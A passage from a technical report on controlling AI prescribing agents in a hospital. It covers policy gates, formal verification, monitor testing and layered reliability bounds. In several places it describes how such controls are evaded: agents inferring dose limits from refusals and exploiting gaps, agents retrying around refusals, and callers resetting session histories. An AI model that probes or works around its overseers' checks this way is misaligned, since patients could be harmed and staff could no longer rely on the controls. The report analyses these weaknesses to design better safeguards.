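Such rules are easy to get wrong when agents send several requests at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) repeats AWS's example of a 5,000-dollar cap and three simultaneous transfers of 2,000 dollars. A rule that adds up completed transfers lets all three through, because the total is still zero when the requests arrive, whereas a rule that adds up requests stops the third. Two simultaneous 60 mg orders could get past a dose rule in the same way.

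The new rules also make assurance harder. InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated analysis doesn't support conditions on history, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Ray's proof shows that some rules of this kind can be analysed in principle, but a hospital that adopts them today would lose the automated analysis that makes Cedar attractive.

Session boundaries create more problems for a dose limit. AWS warns that its per-session limits are not a security control against a determined caller, because the caller supplies the session identifier and can start a new session with an empty history. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* adds that two authenticated callers get separate histories even if they send the same identifier. So if two of the hospital's agents with separate identities each order 60 mg for the same patient, neither history contains both orders. Changing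 a history rule also ends the open sessions, and new ones start with empty histories.

A rule can cover at most 24 hours, which is too short for methotrexate. Patients with arthritis take it once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. The hospital would therefore have to calculate each patient's total from the pharmacy's record and supply it to the gate as a fact. Session rules are better suited to the order of steps within one task.

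AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* promises "deterministic enforcement with strong guarantees". According to the same page, a rule can use a score from a guardrail, such as a rating of how likely a text is to be an attack. The engine applies the threshold deterministically, but the score can be wrong. A claim about the hospital's gate would have to list these rules separately, because Ray's first theorem covers them only if the scores are always right.

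AWS also offers a mode that only logs what a rule would have decided. This helps find rules that would block too many ordinary orders, but it can't show what an agent would have tried after a refusal. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* claims that the agent doesn't see the policy's logic and "cannot reason around it". The hospital's agents can still infer a limit from the orders that are refused. That does no harm if the ceiling is right and covers every route and session, but the agents could use what they learned wherever the ceiling doesn't apply.

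## What formal verification proves, and where verified systems still fail

A gate can enforce a dose ceiling in principle, but the hospital still has to know that the program in its own gate does so for every order the agents might send. Tests can try only some of those orders. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover all of them, and engineers have applied it to compilers, operating systems and encryption. Other people have searched the verified programs for faults, which provides some evidence of how well a proof protects against them.

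### A theorem for the gate

A proof about the gate starts with a model and a specification. The model is a mathematical description of the program, here a function that takes the patient's record and an order and returns "release" or "block". The specification states precisely what the program must do. A theorem links the two:

*For every record r and every order o, if gate(r, o) = release, then total(r, o) ≤ cap(r, o).*

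The total is the new dose plus any doses of the same drug already ordered for that period. The cap is 1 mg per kilogram of the recorded weight. For a gate this simple, the proof is short. Only one path through the program ends in "release", and it includes a check that the total is within the cap, so no order that takes the total above the cap can be released. A second program, the proof checker, rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

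Because the theorem covers every order, nobody has to predict what the agents will propose. *Containment Verification* (2026) builds on this idea by treating the AI as a procedure that might return any action and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Engineers first write a short, abstract version of the containment layer that defines safe behaviour. They then prove that every step of the real layer corresponds to a step the abstract version allows. With such a proof, the hospital could change the agents' language model without proving the gate again.

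A patient can receive an overdose even if the theorem is true, because the ceiling may be wrongly set at 10 mg per kg, the weight may have been recorded two years ago, or the order may reach the pharmacy by another route. The model also handles one order at a time, so the theorem doesn't cover a server that checks two 60 mg orders at once.

A gate that blocks every order satisfies the theorem. The hospital therefore also needs a proof that it releases every order that meets all the gate's conditions.

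### How the Cedar team checked its engine

Cedar is the rule language behind AWS's agent gate. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of the engine that evaluates the rules. One is a model of 1,673 lines in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. The other is the production code, 15,693 lines of Rust, which adds faster methods, better error messages and a parser for the rules. The team proved theorems about the model and then tested whether the production code behaved like it, so the link between the proofs and the running program rests on testing.

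The team had considered verifying the Rust code directly, but found that the available tools couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library. Running the Lean version in production would have required engineers who knew Lean, and there are few of them.

The team proved seven properties of the model. For example, a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule, the order of evaluation makes no difference, and the engine always finishes. The hardest proof concerned the validator, which checks rules before anyone uses them. It showed that if a rule passes the validator and requests have the expected form, evaluating the rule will never cause a type error, such as a reference to a field that doesn't exist.

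The team compares the two versions by giving both the same millions of randomly generated rules, records and requests every day. Where no model exists, it tests the production code against stated properties. For example, printing a rule and reading it back should produce the same rule.

| Method | What the team checked | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The validator | 4 |
| Random comparison with the model | Production authoriser and validator | 10 |
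| Random tests of stated properties | Parser, formatter and validator | 11 |

One of the ten disagreements came from an error in the model, not the production code. Random testing also missed at least nine bugs. One could make the validator run forever, but the inputs that triggered it were so rare that only the attempt to prove that the validator always terminates exposed the bug. Another was in the operation that checks whether a user belongs to a group, such as whether a doctor belongs to a hospital's cardiology team. The developers have fixed all these bugs.

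Cedar is also designed to ignore any rule that causes an error during evaluation, which could allow an overdose even though every theorem holds. Suppose the hospital permits dose changes in general and forbids those above the ceiling, but an engineer misspells "weight" in the second rule. That rule causes an error, the engine skips it, and the overdose goes through. Cedar's validator should catch the misspelling if the hospital runs it. Putting the ceiling in the permitting rule as well would be safer, because an error there leaves the order without permission.

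The Cedar team needed about 3.4 lines of proof for each line of model, so a gate with a 500-line model might need 1,700 lines of proof. Writing proofs is getting faster. A June 2026 talk on the Lean website describes 39,000 lines of proofs about a programming language, written in 27 working days with help from Claude. The work was estimated to take five to six months without AI. A small gate is therefore a realistic candidate for proof, even for a supplier without a large research team.

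### What testers found in verified software

A compiler turns a program's source code into machine code, so a faulty compiler can produce machine code that lacks a property proved of the source. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 11 compilers with Csmith, which writes random C programs that have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler both crashed and silently produced wrong code.

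One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved much of it correct. Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in its unverified front end, the part that first processes the source code. Two more arose because the formal description of a processor left out the limit on the size of a number, though the assembler, a later tool, caught the error. In the middle end, which rearranges code to make it faster, Csmith found 49 bugs in the compiler GCC and 75 in LLVM, but none in CompCert after about six CPU-years of testing. This is strong evidence for the proofs, although *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, reports that other researchers have since found two bugs in verified parts of CompCert, one missed because the specification was incomplete and the other because an axiom was false.

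The hospital's gate also has to work with networks, disks and other servers. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months searching for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers. They read the code, then tested it with duplicated packets, failed disk writes and other faults. They found 16 bugs: 11 in the code that connects the verified part to the network and disk, three in the verification tools and two in specifications. They found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, although mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs.

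One of the 11 bugs could easily occur in a hospital. Verdi used line breaks to separate commands but didn't check for line breaks inside a command, so a client could hide a second command in the text of the first. If the link to the pharmacy had the same bug, an agent's note to the nurse could contain a second order, and the pharmacy would receive two orders when the gate had approved only one.

Fonseca and colleagues also changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off its protection against carrying out the same request twice. The program still passed verification because its specification did not cover duplicates. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant it to, so one of the 16 bugs is disputed. The study covered only three systems, all prototypes, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

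More recent evidence comes from lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that decompressing the compressed version of any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, April 2026) describes an attack on the library by a Claude agent. The theorems and documentation had been removed so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified. Sixteen test programs ran in parallel for about 19 hours, executed the code 105,823,818 times and found no memory error in the verified code.

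Two bugs turned up outside the proofs. The unverified code that unpacks archives used the file size stated in an archive without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the code beneath every Lean program. For an extremely large request, the runtime reserved only about 23 bytes and then allowed far more data to be written there.

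The tests mostly looked for crashes and memory errors rather than wrong output, and Lean prevents many memory errors even in programs without proofs. The 105 million executions are therefore better evidence about memory safety than about the compression theorem. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, though the library has other proofs about its compression methods.

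### The dispute over verified cryptography

Most of the failures so far were in parts that nobody claimed to have proved. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) accuses the company Cryspen of blurring the line between what it has verified and what it hasn't. He describes 13 vulnerabilities in two of its cryptographic libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal.

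Cryspen published a reply by its chief research scientist, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), after the first of these findings. He writes that the library is young and only partly verified, that the repository documents which parts are verified, and that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. He points to HACL\*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source. Its developers had to correct specifications twice in nine years, while users more often found bugs in the small amount of unverified C code around it.

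Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, then examined the verified part and published three more errors. Two were in the specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard. One of these was a rounding constant copied from the formula above it, so expanding a compressed zero could give 832 instead of zero. The program did this correctly, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed, but the build settings made the proof tool accept that part without checking it. The third error was a lemma stating that numbers between 0 and 4,095 fit in a single bit. The default settings skipped that proof too because it was slow, while the project's status table listed the file as fully verified.

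This account comes from a firm that sells security services and was in open conflict with Cryspen. The arithmetic is easy to check, though, and VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* independently lists several of the bugs in unverified code and the versions that fixed them. The two specification errors don't contradict Bhargavan's claim about verified *code*, since the program was right in both cases, but that claim doesn't help a customer who relied on the status table. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in AWS's verified cryptography, but also found that the two projects differed greatly in how they documented their limits and reran their proofs.

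### Five causes, and the evidence for each

These failures have five main causes, and more proofs of the same kind would prevent only some of them.

| Cause | Failure in verified software | Equivalent in the hospital | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | The copied rounding constant; IronFleet's missing rule on duplicates | A ceiling of 10 mg per kg | Worked examples from pharmacists; proofs that fail when someone breaks the code |
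| Unverified neighbour | Verdi's hidden commands; lean-zip's archive reader | A note to the nurse that the pharmacy reads as an order | Tests with malformed input, duplicates and failed writes |
| Trusted computing base | The overflow in Lean's runtime | A fault in the gate's operating system or compiler | Independent proof checkers; comparison of compilers; prompt updates |
| Configuration | Cryspen's skipped proofs | A gate left in a mode that only logs its verdicts | A record that every proof ran; a check of the settings in service |
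| Changed environment | A processor flaw that broke a property proved for seL4 | Agents that start prescribing for children | A list of assumptions, each with someone who must review it after a change |

Of the 29 bugs in the studies by Fonseca and Kobeissi, 20 came from unverified components connected to the verified code. Neither study sampled bugs at random, but a hospital with a limited budget should start by testing the gate's connections to the patient record and the pharmacy system. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that tests such connections and detects 13 of their 16 bugs. They designed it using those same bugs, so it would probably catch a smaller share elsewhere.

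Fonseca and colleagues suggest testing the specification by breaking the program on purpose and seeing whether the proof fails. The hospital's supplier could delete the line that adds earlier doses to the total. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't cover two 60 mg orders. This test can't find a ceiling that is wrong by a factor of ten, because the program and the specification would both use the same wrong number. A pharmacist could find that error by calculating the right verdict for twenty imaginary patients.

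The trusted computing base is harder to test because it contains so much code that the hospital didn't write. Several groups have written their own version of Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, and a disagreement between two versions exposes a bug that running either alone would not reveal. This guards against errors in checking the proof, but not against errors in the running program. The tools that translate code into a form suitable for proof are another weak point. Kobeissi (2026) argues in *Verification Facade* that the tool Cryspen uses can distort security-relevant behaviour, in which case the proof is about a slightly different program.

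A proof also applies only to one version of a program and one set of assumptions. Bhargavan calls formal proofs "living artifacts", and Cryspen's policy is to rerun verification on every change, although the skipped modules show that a rerun can leave out the proof that matters. Assumptions can also turn out to be wrong when the program hasn't changed. Developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel proved that information could flow only where the security policy allowed. Five years later, researchers discovered Spectre, a processor flaw that let information leak through a route the proof didn't cover.

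AWS tells its customers that organisations need "mathematical certainty" that their policies will behave as intended. *SoK* quotes the computer scientist Moshe Vardi's assessment that, in retrospect, the hope for such certainty was "idealized, and not fully realistic". *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity* (2024) argues that people must assume any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. That argument may not apply to a small gate, but it does apply to the operating system the gate runs on.

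### Whether a proof can reach the patient

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI want guarantees about what happens in the world as well as what software does, so their verifier needs a world model in addition to a specification. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, this model should include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more outcomes than could really happen.

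For the hospital, the specification might be that no patient ever has more than 150 mg of the blood thinner in the body. Suppose the agents order 60 mg every 12 hours. If the body clears half the drug in that time, the amount just after each dose levels off at 120 mg, and the proof succeeds. But if the patient's kidneys are failing and the body needs 36 hours to clear half, the amount climbs to about 290 mg. A proof based on a world model that leaves out kidney function would still be valid, even though this patient is in danger.

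Supporters respond by building caution into the model. The hospital could assume that everyone clears the drug as slowly as the patients with failing kidneys. The proof would then cover both groups, but the largest permitted dose would be 31 mg, about half of what most patients need. The approach also allows a distribution over world models, which assigns a probability to each level of kidney function. The guarantee then depends on how well the hospital knows its patients' kidney function, which it has to learn from blood tests.

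Bloomfield and Rushby's objection about missing steps matters most here, because a pharmacist would have asked about kidneys during hazard analysis or requirements validation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows the world model to be incomplete, as long as it has the detail that the specification and setting require. That is sensible, but somebody has to decide how much detail is enough, and the verifier can't. The pharmacist can at least read a written model and notice that the kidneys are missing, which isn't possible with an unwritten assumption.

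Social effects are even harder to verify formally. For example, junior doctors may never learn to prescribe without the agents. Proving that this won't happen would require equations for how doctors gain and lose skill on a busy ward. Researchers could write such equations, but only observations of doctors at work would give anyone reason to believe them, and the hospital could act on those observations without a proof.

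*Containment Verification* makes a smaller claim that is easier to defend. Its proof stops at the boundary between the AI and the systems it acts on, so it doesn't require a model of kidneys or doctors. The hospital could aim now for the same kind of proof that the dose ceiling is enforced and that high-risk orders wait for a doctor's approval. The proof would not show whether the ceiling is low enough for a patient with failing kidneys, which is a medical question.

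## Testing the control plane and combining its layers

A proof can establish that the gate enforces the dose ceiling, but nobody can prove that the learned monitor will recognise an order based on another patient's blood result, or that the doctor will refuse it. The hospital has to rely on tests for those layers, then combine the results into one figure for the control plane, which must miss no more than 1 harmful order in 18,250.

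### How many tests without a failure

Suppose the control plane has a pfd of p, and testers send it n harmful orders that are independent of each other. The chance that it stops all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, the testers need so many orders that a control plane exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of stopping every one. Solving for n gives:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − pfd)

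For a pfd of 1 in 18,250, n is about 54,700 at 95 per cent confidence. At the hospital's five demands a day, that is 30 years of live operation without a miss, or 46 years for 99 per cent confidence. Ladkin and Littlewood's *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015) approximates n by dividing 3 by the pfd for 95 per cent confidence, or 4.6 by the pfd for 99 per cent.

| Part under test | Limit | Harmful orders without a miss, at 95% confidence | Time at five demands a day |
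|---|---|---|---|
| Whole control plane | 1 in 18,250 | 54,700 | 30 years |
| Gate, if the monitor gets a credit of 0.1 | 1 in 1,825 | 5,466 | 3 years |
| Gate, if the monitor and doctor each get 0.1 | 1 in 182 | 544 | 3.6 months |
| Monitor alone | 1 in 10 | 29 | 6 days |

The hospital can't wait 30 years, but it can simulate demands. A gate that responds within 200 milliseconds would get through 54,700 orders in about three hours. Collecting that many orders is harder, because each must be actually harmful and resemble what the agents would propose. If a pharmacist needs three minutes to check each one, checking them all takes about 2,700 hours. The hospital can't speed up the doctor either, so it has to test the layers separately.

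Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed how little an assessor with no prior opinion of a system can learn from a failure-free run. After any period without a failure, such an assessor should give even odds that the system will fail within another period of the same length. If the hospital's control plane gets through its first year without a miss, the assessor should give it a 50 per cent chance of a clean second year and only a 1 in 11 chance of getting through the next ten years without a miss.

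In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated the test time for flight software with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be about 114 years. The paper allows one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time, and the hospital's gate fits that description fairly well.

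The hospital's target is also much less demanding than aviation's. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, think random testing can credibly support a pfd down to about 10⁻⁴, and the hospital needs 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, say the assessment of a proposed British nuclear reactor might involve 50,000 test cases. A set of 54,700 is therefore near the limit of what the nuclear industry attempts.

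If the gate misses an order and engineers fix it, the count goes back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could be. Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the common ones show up early. In their data from a command and control system, the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, from 289 to 1,054 units, while total testing rose nearly twelvefold.

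### When the result stops applying

The formula requires the test orders to have the same distribution as the orders the agents will later propose. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that "the same" means identical. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches a program into maintenance mode. That combination never appears in the records of past use. If it sometimes appears in a new customer's inputs, the program will fail on those inputs however good its history is. In the hospital, an order for a dummy patient called "Test" could have the same effect.

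They also describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. A supplier's list of what its gate depends on should therefore be tested too.

Somebody also has to notice every failure. This is easy in a simulation, where the testers know that all the orders are harmful. On the wards, a missed overdose may look like a patient getting sicker. If staff recognise only half the misses, the hospital needs about 109,000 live demands without a *recognised* miss, which would take 60 years.

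Demands are hard to count because they have to be independent. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, count a nuclear reactor's whole path from normal operation to shutdown as one demand, even though the computer checks its sensors many times along the way. By the same reasoning, an agent's original order and its four attempts to get round a refusal make up one demand. If a laboratory changes its units and the agents misread 40 patients' results in an afternoon, the 40 harmful orders give the hospital far fewer than 40 independent tests, because they share a cause.

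Attackers weaken the result in a different way, because they don't choose orders at random. A fault that affects 1 harmful order in 100,000 has almost no effect on the pfd. But once an attacker finds it, they can use it in every malicious order, and for those orders the pfd is 1. A proof that covers every possible order doesn't have this weakness. The hospital should report attack tests separately, including the testers' skill, hours and results.

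An update to the agents' language model can invalidate the test result even if the gate hasn't changed. Suppose the gate misses 1 in 100 overdoses that an agent has divided between tablets and an infusion. If 1 harmful order in 1,000 is of this kind, the fault adds 1 in 100,000 to the pfd. If a new model divides 1 in 10 harmful orders this way, the fault adds 1 in 1,000, which is 18 times the limit for the whole control plane.

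With monthly updates, each model produces only about 150 live demands before the next one replaces it. If the monitor misses none of them, they support a pfd of about 1 in 50. The hospital therefore has to repeat the simulated tests before every update, using new orders collected from the new model. Updating the monitor is a bigger problem, because it changes the layer under test as well as the demands on it.

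### Measuring the learned monitor

The monitor will miss some harmful orders, so the hospital has to estimate how often this happens. If the monitor misses 50 of 1,000 representative harmful orders, the estimated miss rate is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3.7 to 6.5 per cent. The following calculations use 5 per cent as an illustration, but this is optimistic because Gemma-2-9B blocked most legitimate tasks when it achieved a low miss rate in Ray's experiments.

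The average miss rate can hide poor performance on the orders that matter most. A monitor could miss 0.7 per cent of obvious overdoses, which the gate would stop anyway, and 15 per cent of the subtler errors that no rule covers. If the subtler errors make up 30 per cent of the test set, the overall miss rate is still 5 per cent. The hospital should ask for a separate miss rate for the orders that only the monitor can catch.

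Measuring false alarms requires a separate test set of harmless orders, and even a low false-alarm rate can create a lot of work. Of the hospital's 50,000 daily orders, 5 are harmful. A monitor that wrongly holds 1 per cent of the rest would hold about 500 orders a day, of which fewer than 5 would be harmful. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 25 hours of pharmacists' time a day. The pharmacists would soon release held orders without reading them, and the monitor's measured miss rate would no longer indicate how many harmful orders reach patients.

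A false alarm can also be dangerous in itself. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went into a series of stalls in May 1997. A monitoring mechanism treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as evidence of a data bus fault. The roll rates were real, but the mechanism reset the bus, and the instrument displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover.

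That monitor worked as specified, but its designers had chosen a poor sign of the fault they were looking for. The hospital's monitor could fail in the same way by holding a morphine order for a dying patient who has needed very high doses for weeks. Such doses are usually errors, but holding this one would leave the patient in pain. The false-alarm test set should therefore include unusual patients, and testers should count the wrongly held orders and record the harm from each.

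### Breaking parts on purpose

Random orders rarely test what happens when part of the control plane breaks. Engineers test this with fault injection, deliberately causing a fault and observing the response. The hospital can take its list of faults from the hazard table and from failures elsewhere, such as the blank fields that crashed Google's Service Control.

| Injected fault | Correct response |
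|---|---|
| A new dose table has an empty cell | The gate rejects the new table and keeps using the old one |
| The patient record takes a minute to respond | The order stays on hold and a pharmacist gets an alert |
| The monitor stops responding | The gate keeps enforcing its rules, and a pharmacist reviews the orders the monitor should have seen |
| The gate restarts while orders are on hold | The orders are still on hold afterwards |
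| The same approved order arrives twice | The pharmacy acts on it once |
| A note to the nurse contains text laid out like an order | The pharmacy treats it as a note |

Engineers should inject these faults in a copy of the system first, then on one ward with a pharmacist ready to take over. They should also try pairs of faults, such as a patient record system that responds slowly during a restart. Fault injection doesn't produce a pfd, because the engineers choose the faults and nobody knows how often each would occur. It can still show that the gate releases its held orders after a restart, and one such result is enough to reject a version.

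The stop switch needs drills that include the people who use it. A drill should start with an ambiguous report from a ward, because deciding to stop may take longer than pressing the switch. It should end when the pharmacy has received the last order from an agent. The hospital places about 35 orders a minute. If a bad update has made 1 order in 100 harmful, a stop that takes four minutes lets about 140 more orders reach the gate, probably including one or two harmful ones.

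Drills also have to cover the recovery, when staff find the urgent doses that fell due during the stop and work through the waiting orders. Some should happen at night with a locum on duty. The hospital would need 29 successful drills in a row for 95 per cent confidence that the stop fails no more than one time in ten. At one drill a month, that takes nearly two and a half years. Drills can therefore justify a credit of about 0.1 at most for the stop switch, and a change of staff or procedure weakens the justification for even that.

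### One layer that may be perfect

The gate and the monitor probably don't fail independently, so multiplying their separate pfds would probably understate how often both fail. A complicated case, such as a child on three interacting drugs, is harder both for the people who write the gate's rules and for the monitor. If the monitor misses an order, the order was probably difficult, so the gate is more likely than usual to miss it too.

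Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this problem for a layer simple enough that it might have no faults. Their work grew out of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might well believe its design has no faults.

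In the hospital, the monitor corresponds to the main system and the gate to the backup. The gate is "perfect" if it will never release a harmful order of the kinds it is supposed to stop. The control plane can miss such an order only if the monitor misses it and the gate is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect gate misses every such order the monitor misses.

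A gate is either perfect or not, whichever order comes next. If an assessor knows the monitor's pfd and the probability that the gate is imperfect, learning that the gate really is imperfect says nothing more about whether the monitor will miss the next order. The assessor can therefore multiply the two probabilities:

pfd of both layers ≤ pfd of the monitor × probability that the gate is not perfect

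If the monitor misses 5 per cent and there is a 1 per cent chance that the gate is imperfect, the bound is 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. With 1,825 demands a year, that is about 0.9 harms a year, nine times the tolerable 0.1. To reach the target with the same monitor, the chance of an imperfect gate would have to be about 1 in 900.

The figure of 0.9 harms a year is an average over two very different possibilities. There is a 99 per cent chance that the gate stops everything it should, and a 1 per cent chance that it is faulty and lets through up to 91 harmful orders a year. The board should see both figures, because a steady rate of 0.9 harms a year is unlikely.

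The 1 per cent is also a judgement about the gate, not a measurement. Zhao and colleagues suggest imagining all the programs that similar teams might have written for the same task with the same methods. The probability of imperfection is the share of those programs that have a fault. Evidence for a low share includes a sound specification, a proof and tests without failures. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible for a well-analysed program. They say that if a test finds a failure, the claim of perfection no longer holds and the developers have to replace the whole layer.

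A supplier's track record alone won't justify putting the probability that the gate is imperfect as low as 1 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, an assessor with no earlier opinion should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). For that probability to reach 99 per cent, the supplier would need to have built 98 similar gates, all known to be perfect. So the hospital has to rely mainly on the proof and on the tests of the gate's specification and connections.

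Tests without failures have a limitation of their own here. Zhao and colleagues report that under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an infinite number of them need not increase an assessor's confidence that a program is perfect, because a program with a tiny pfd would pass them as well. They therefore ask only for a "quasi-perfect" layer, one whose pfd is below some very small number ε. If q is the chance that the gate falls short of this standard, the bound becomes:

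pfd of both layers ≤ ε × (1 − q) + pfd of the monitor × q

For a 99 per cent chance of no miss in ten years, the hospital would set ε at about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷. Showing this by testing alone would take about 5.5 million test orders, which a gate that responds in 200 milliseconds could process in under two weeks. For a rule like the dose ceiling, a separate program can work out the right verdicts. The result still depends on the assumption that the test orders resemble the live ones, which is harder to defend at this level than at 1 in 1,825.

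### Harm that the gate can't express

This applies only to harmful orders that the gate's rules can describe. In the earlier target calculation, only 1 per cent of harmful orders fell outside the rules. Suppose a review of real orders finds the share is 30 per cent, because most of the agents' dangerous mistakes involve the wrong drug for the illness rather than too much of the right one.

Even a perfect gate will pass all of these orders, about 550 a year. A monitor that misses 5 per cent of them lets through about 27. If it misses 15 per cent of these harder cases, it lets through about 82. To meet the target without help from the doctor, the monitor could miss only about 1 in 5,500, and extra proof for the gate would not loosen that requirement.

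### Layers that fail together

The benefit of adding a second monitor depends on how often both monitors miss the same orders. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two safeguards fail together for the same reason.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

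Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But on some inputs, eight programs failed at once. Butler and Finelli give the average failure rate as 0.0007 per input. If the programs had failed independently at that rate, the chance of eight failing together even once in the million tests would have been less than one in a trillion. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem, and when they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were very similar.

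The programmers were students, many with only a few months' work experience, so the amount of overlap may differ for professional teams. Later experiments also found dependent failures. The idea of running several versions is becoming popular again because language models have made programs cheap to write, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). A hospital that has one language model write three gates shouldn't expect them to be more independent than the students' programs, since all three come from a model with the same training.

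Engineers often represent this overlap with the beta factor, β, the share of a layer's failures that also affect the other layer. If each of two monitors has a pfd of p, and their remaining failures are independent, the chance that both miss an order is:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each monitor misses 5 per cent and half of those misses are shared, the share that both miss is 0.025 + 0.025², or about 2.6 per cent. Multiplying 5 per cent by 5 per cent gives 0.25 per cent, about a tenth of the right answer. The last column is the joint miss rate multiplied by the 550 harmful orders a year that the gate can't recognise.

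| Share of misses in common (β) | Both monitors miss | Harmful orders let through each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.70% | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 14 |
| 1 | 5% | 27 |

A draft of IEC 61508's sixth part (IEC, 1997) has an annex on calculating with β and tables for estimating it. The tables are too old to cover language models, so the hospital has to measure the overlap between its two monitors itself. It can run both on the same 1,000 harmful orders and count how many both miss. Monitors from different companies may still share much of their training data, so giving the second monitor different information, such as the patient's diagnosis and recent nursing notes, is likely to help more than choosing one from another company.

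Finding no shared misses in a test doesn't show that the layers fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version of a program fails once in 10,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. Assuming independence would then give a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Littlewood and Povyakalo offer a more cautious way to use such tests. The assessor states only how confident they are that two layers fail together no more often than independent layers would, then takes the most pessimistic average pfd that fits this belief and updates it with the test results. In their example, each layer misses 1 in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 90 per cent confident. The joint pfd starts at about 1 in 10,000 and falls to about 1 in 48,000 after 2,000 demands without a system failure.

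That would meet the hospital's target with far fewer than 54,700 tests, but the number needed depends heavily on the assessor's opinion. In another example, with layers that miss 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, an assessor needs 43,667 failure-free demands to claim 1 in a million with a 10 per cent doubt, but only 1,055 with a 1 per cent doubt. An assessor who reports 1 per cent should have to explain what evidence replaced the other 42,000 tests. The example also treats the layers' own pfds as known, and no hospital monitor is close to missing only 1 in 1,000.

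The gate and the monitor can also fail together, usually through something they share. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby explain that the computer that moved fuel between tanks could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system used its readings only if both fuel computers had failed, probably because the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The backup therefore depended on the aircraft correctly detecting whether the main computers had failed.

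To allow for such causes, Littlewood and Rushby add to their bound a term C, the probability that something defeats both layers at once. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for two well-separated layers, which would add about 0.02 harms a year at the hospital. The hospital's layers are not well separated, because the gate and the monitor both read the patient's weight from the same record. If a wrong weight hides 1 in 1,000 harmful orders from both layers, that alone causes 1.8 harms a year. Sending the gate a reading directly from the ward's scales would remove much of this risk.

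Even two fully independent monitors would leave the hospital above its target while 30 per cent of harmful orders lie outside the rules. Requiring agents to submit facts that the gate can check, such as the blood result behind each order, reduces that share. If it fell to 1 per cent, two monitors with half their misses in common and a gate with a 1 per cent chance of imperfection would let through about 0.9 harmful orders a year. A doctor who independently caught nine in ten of those would bring the total to 0.09, just under the target, leaving almost no allowance for a wrong weight.

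## Arranging an independent audit

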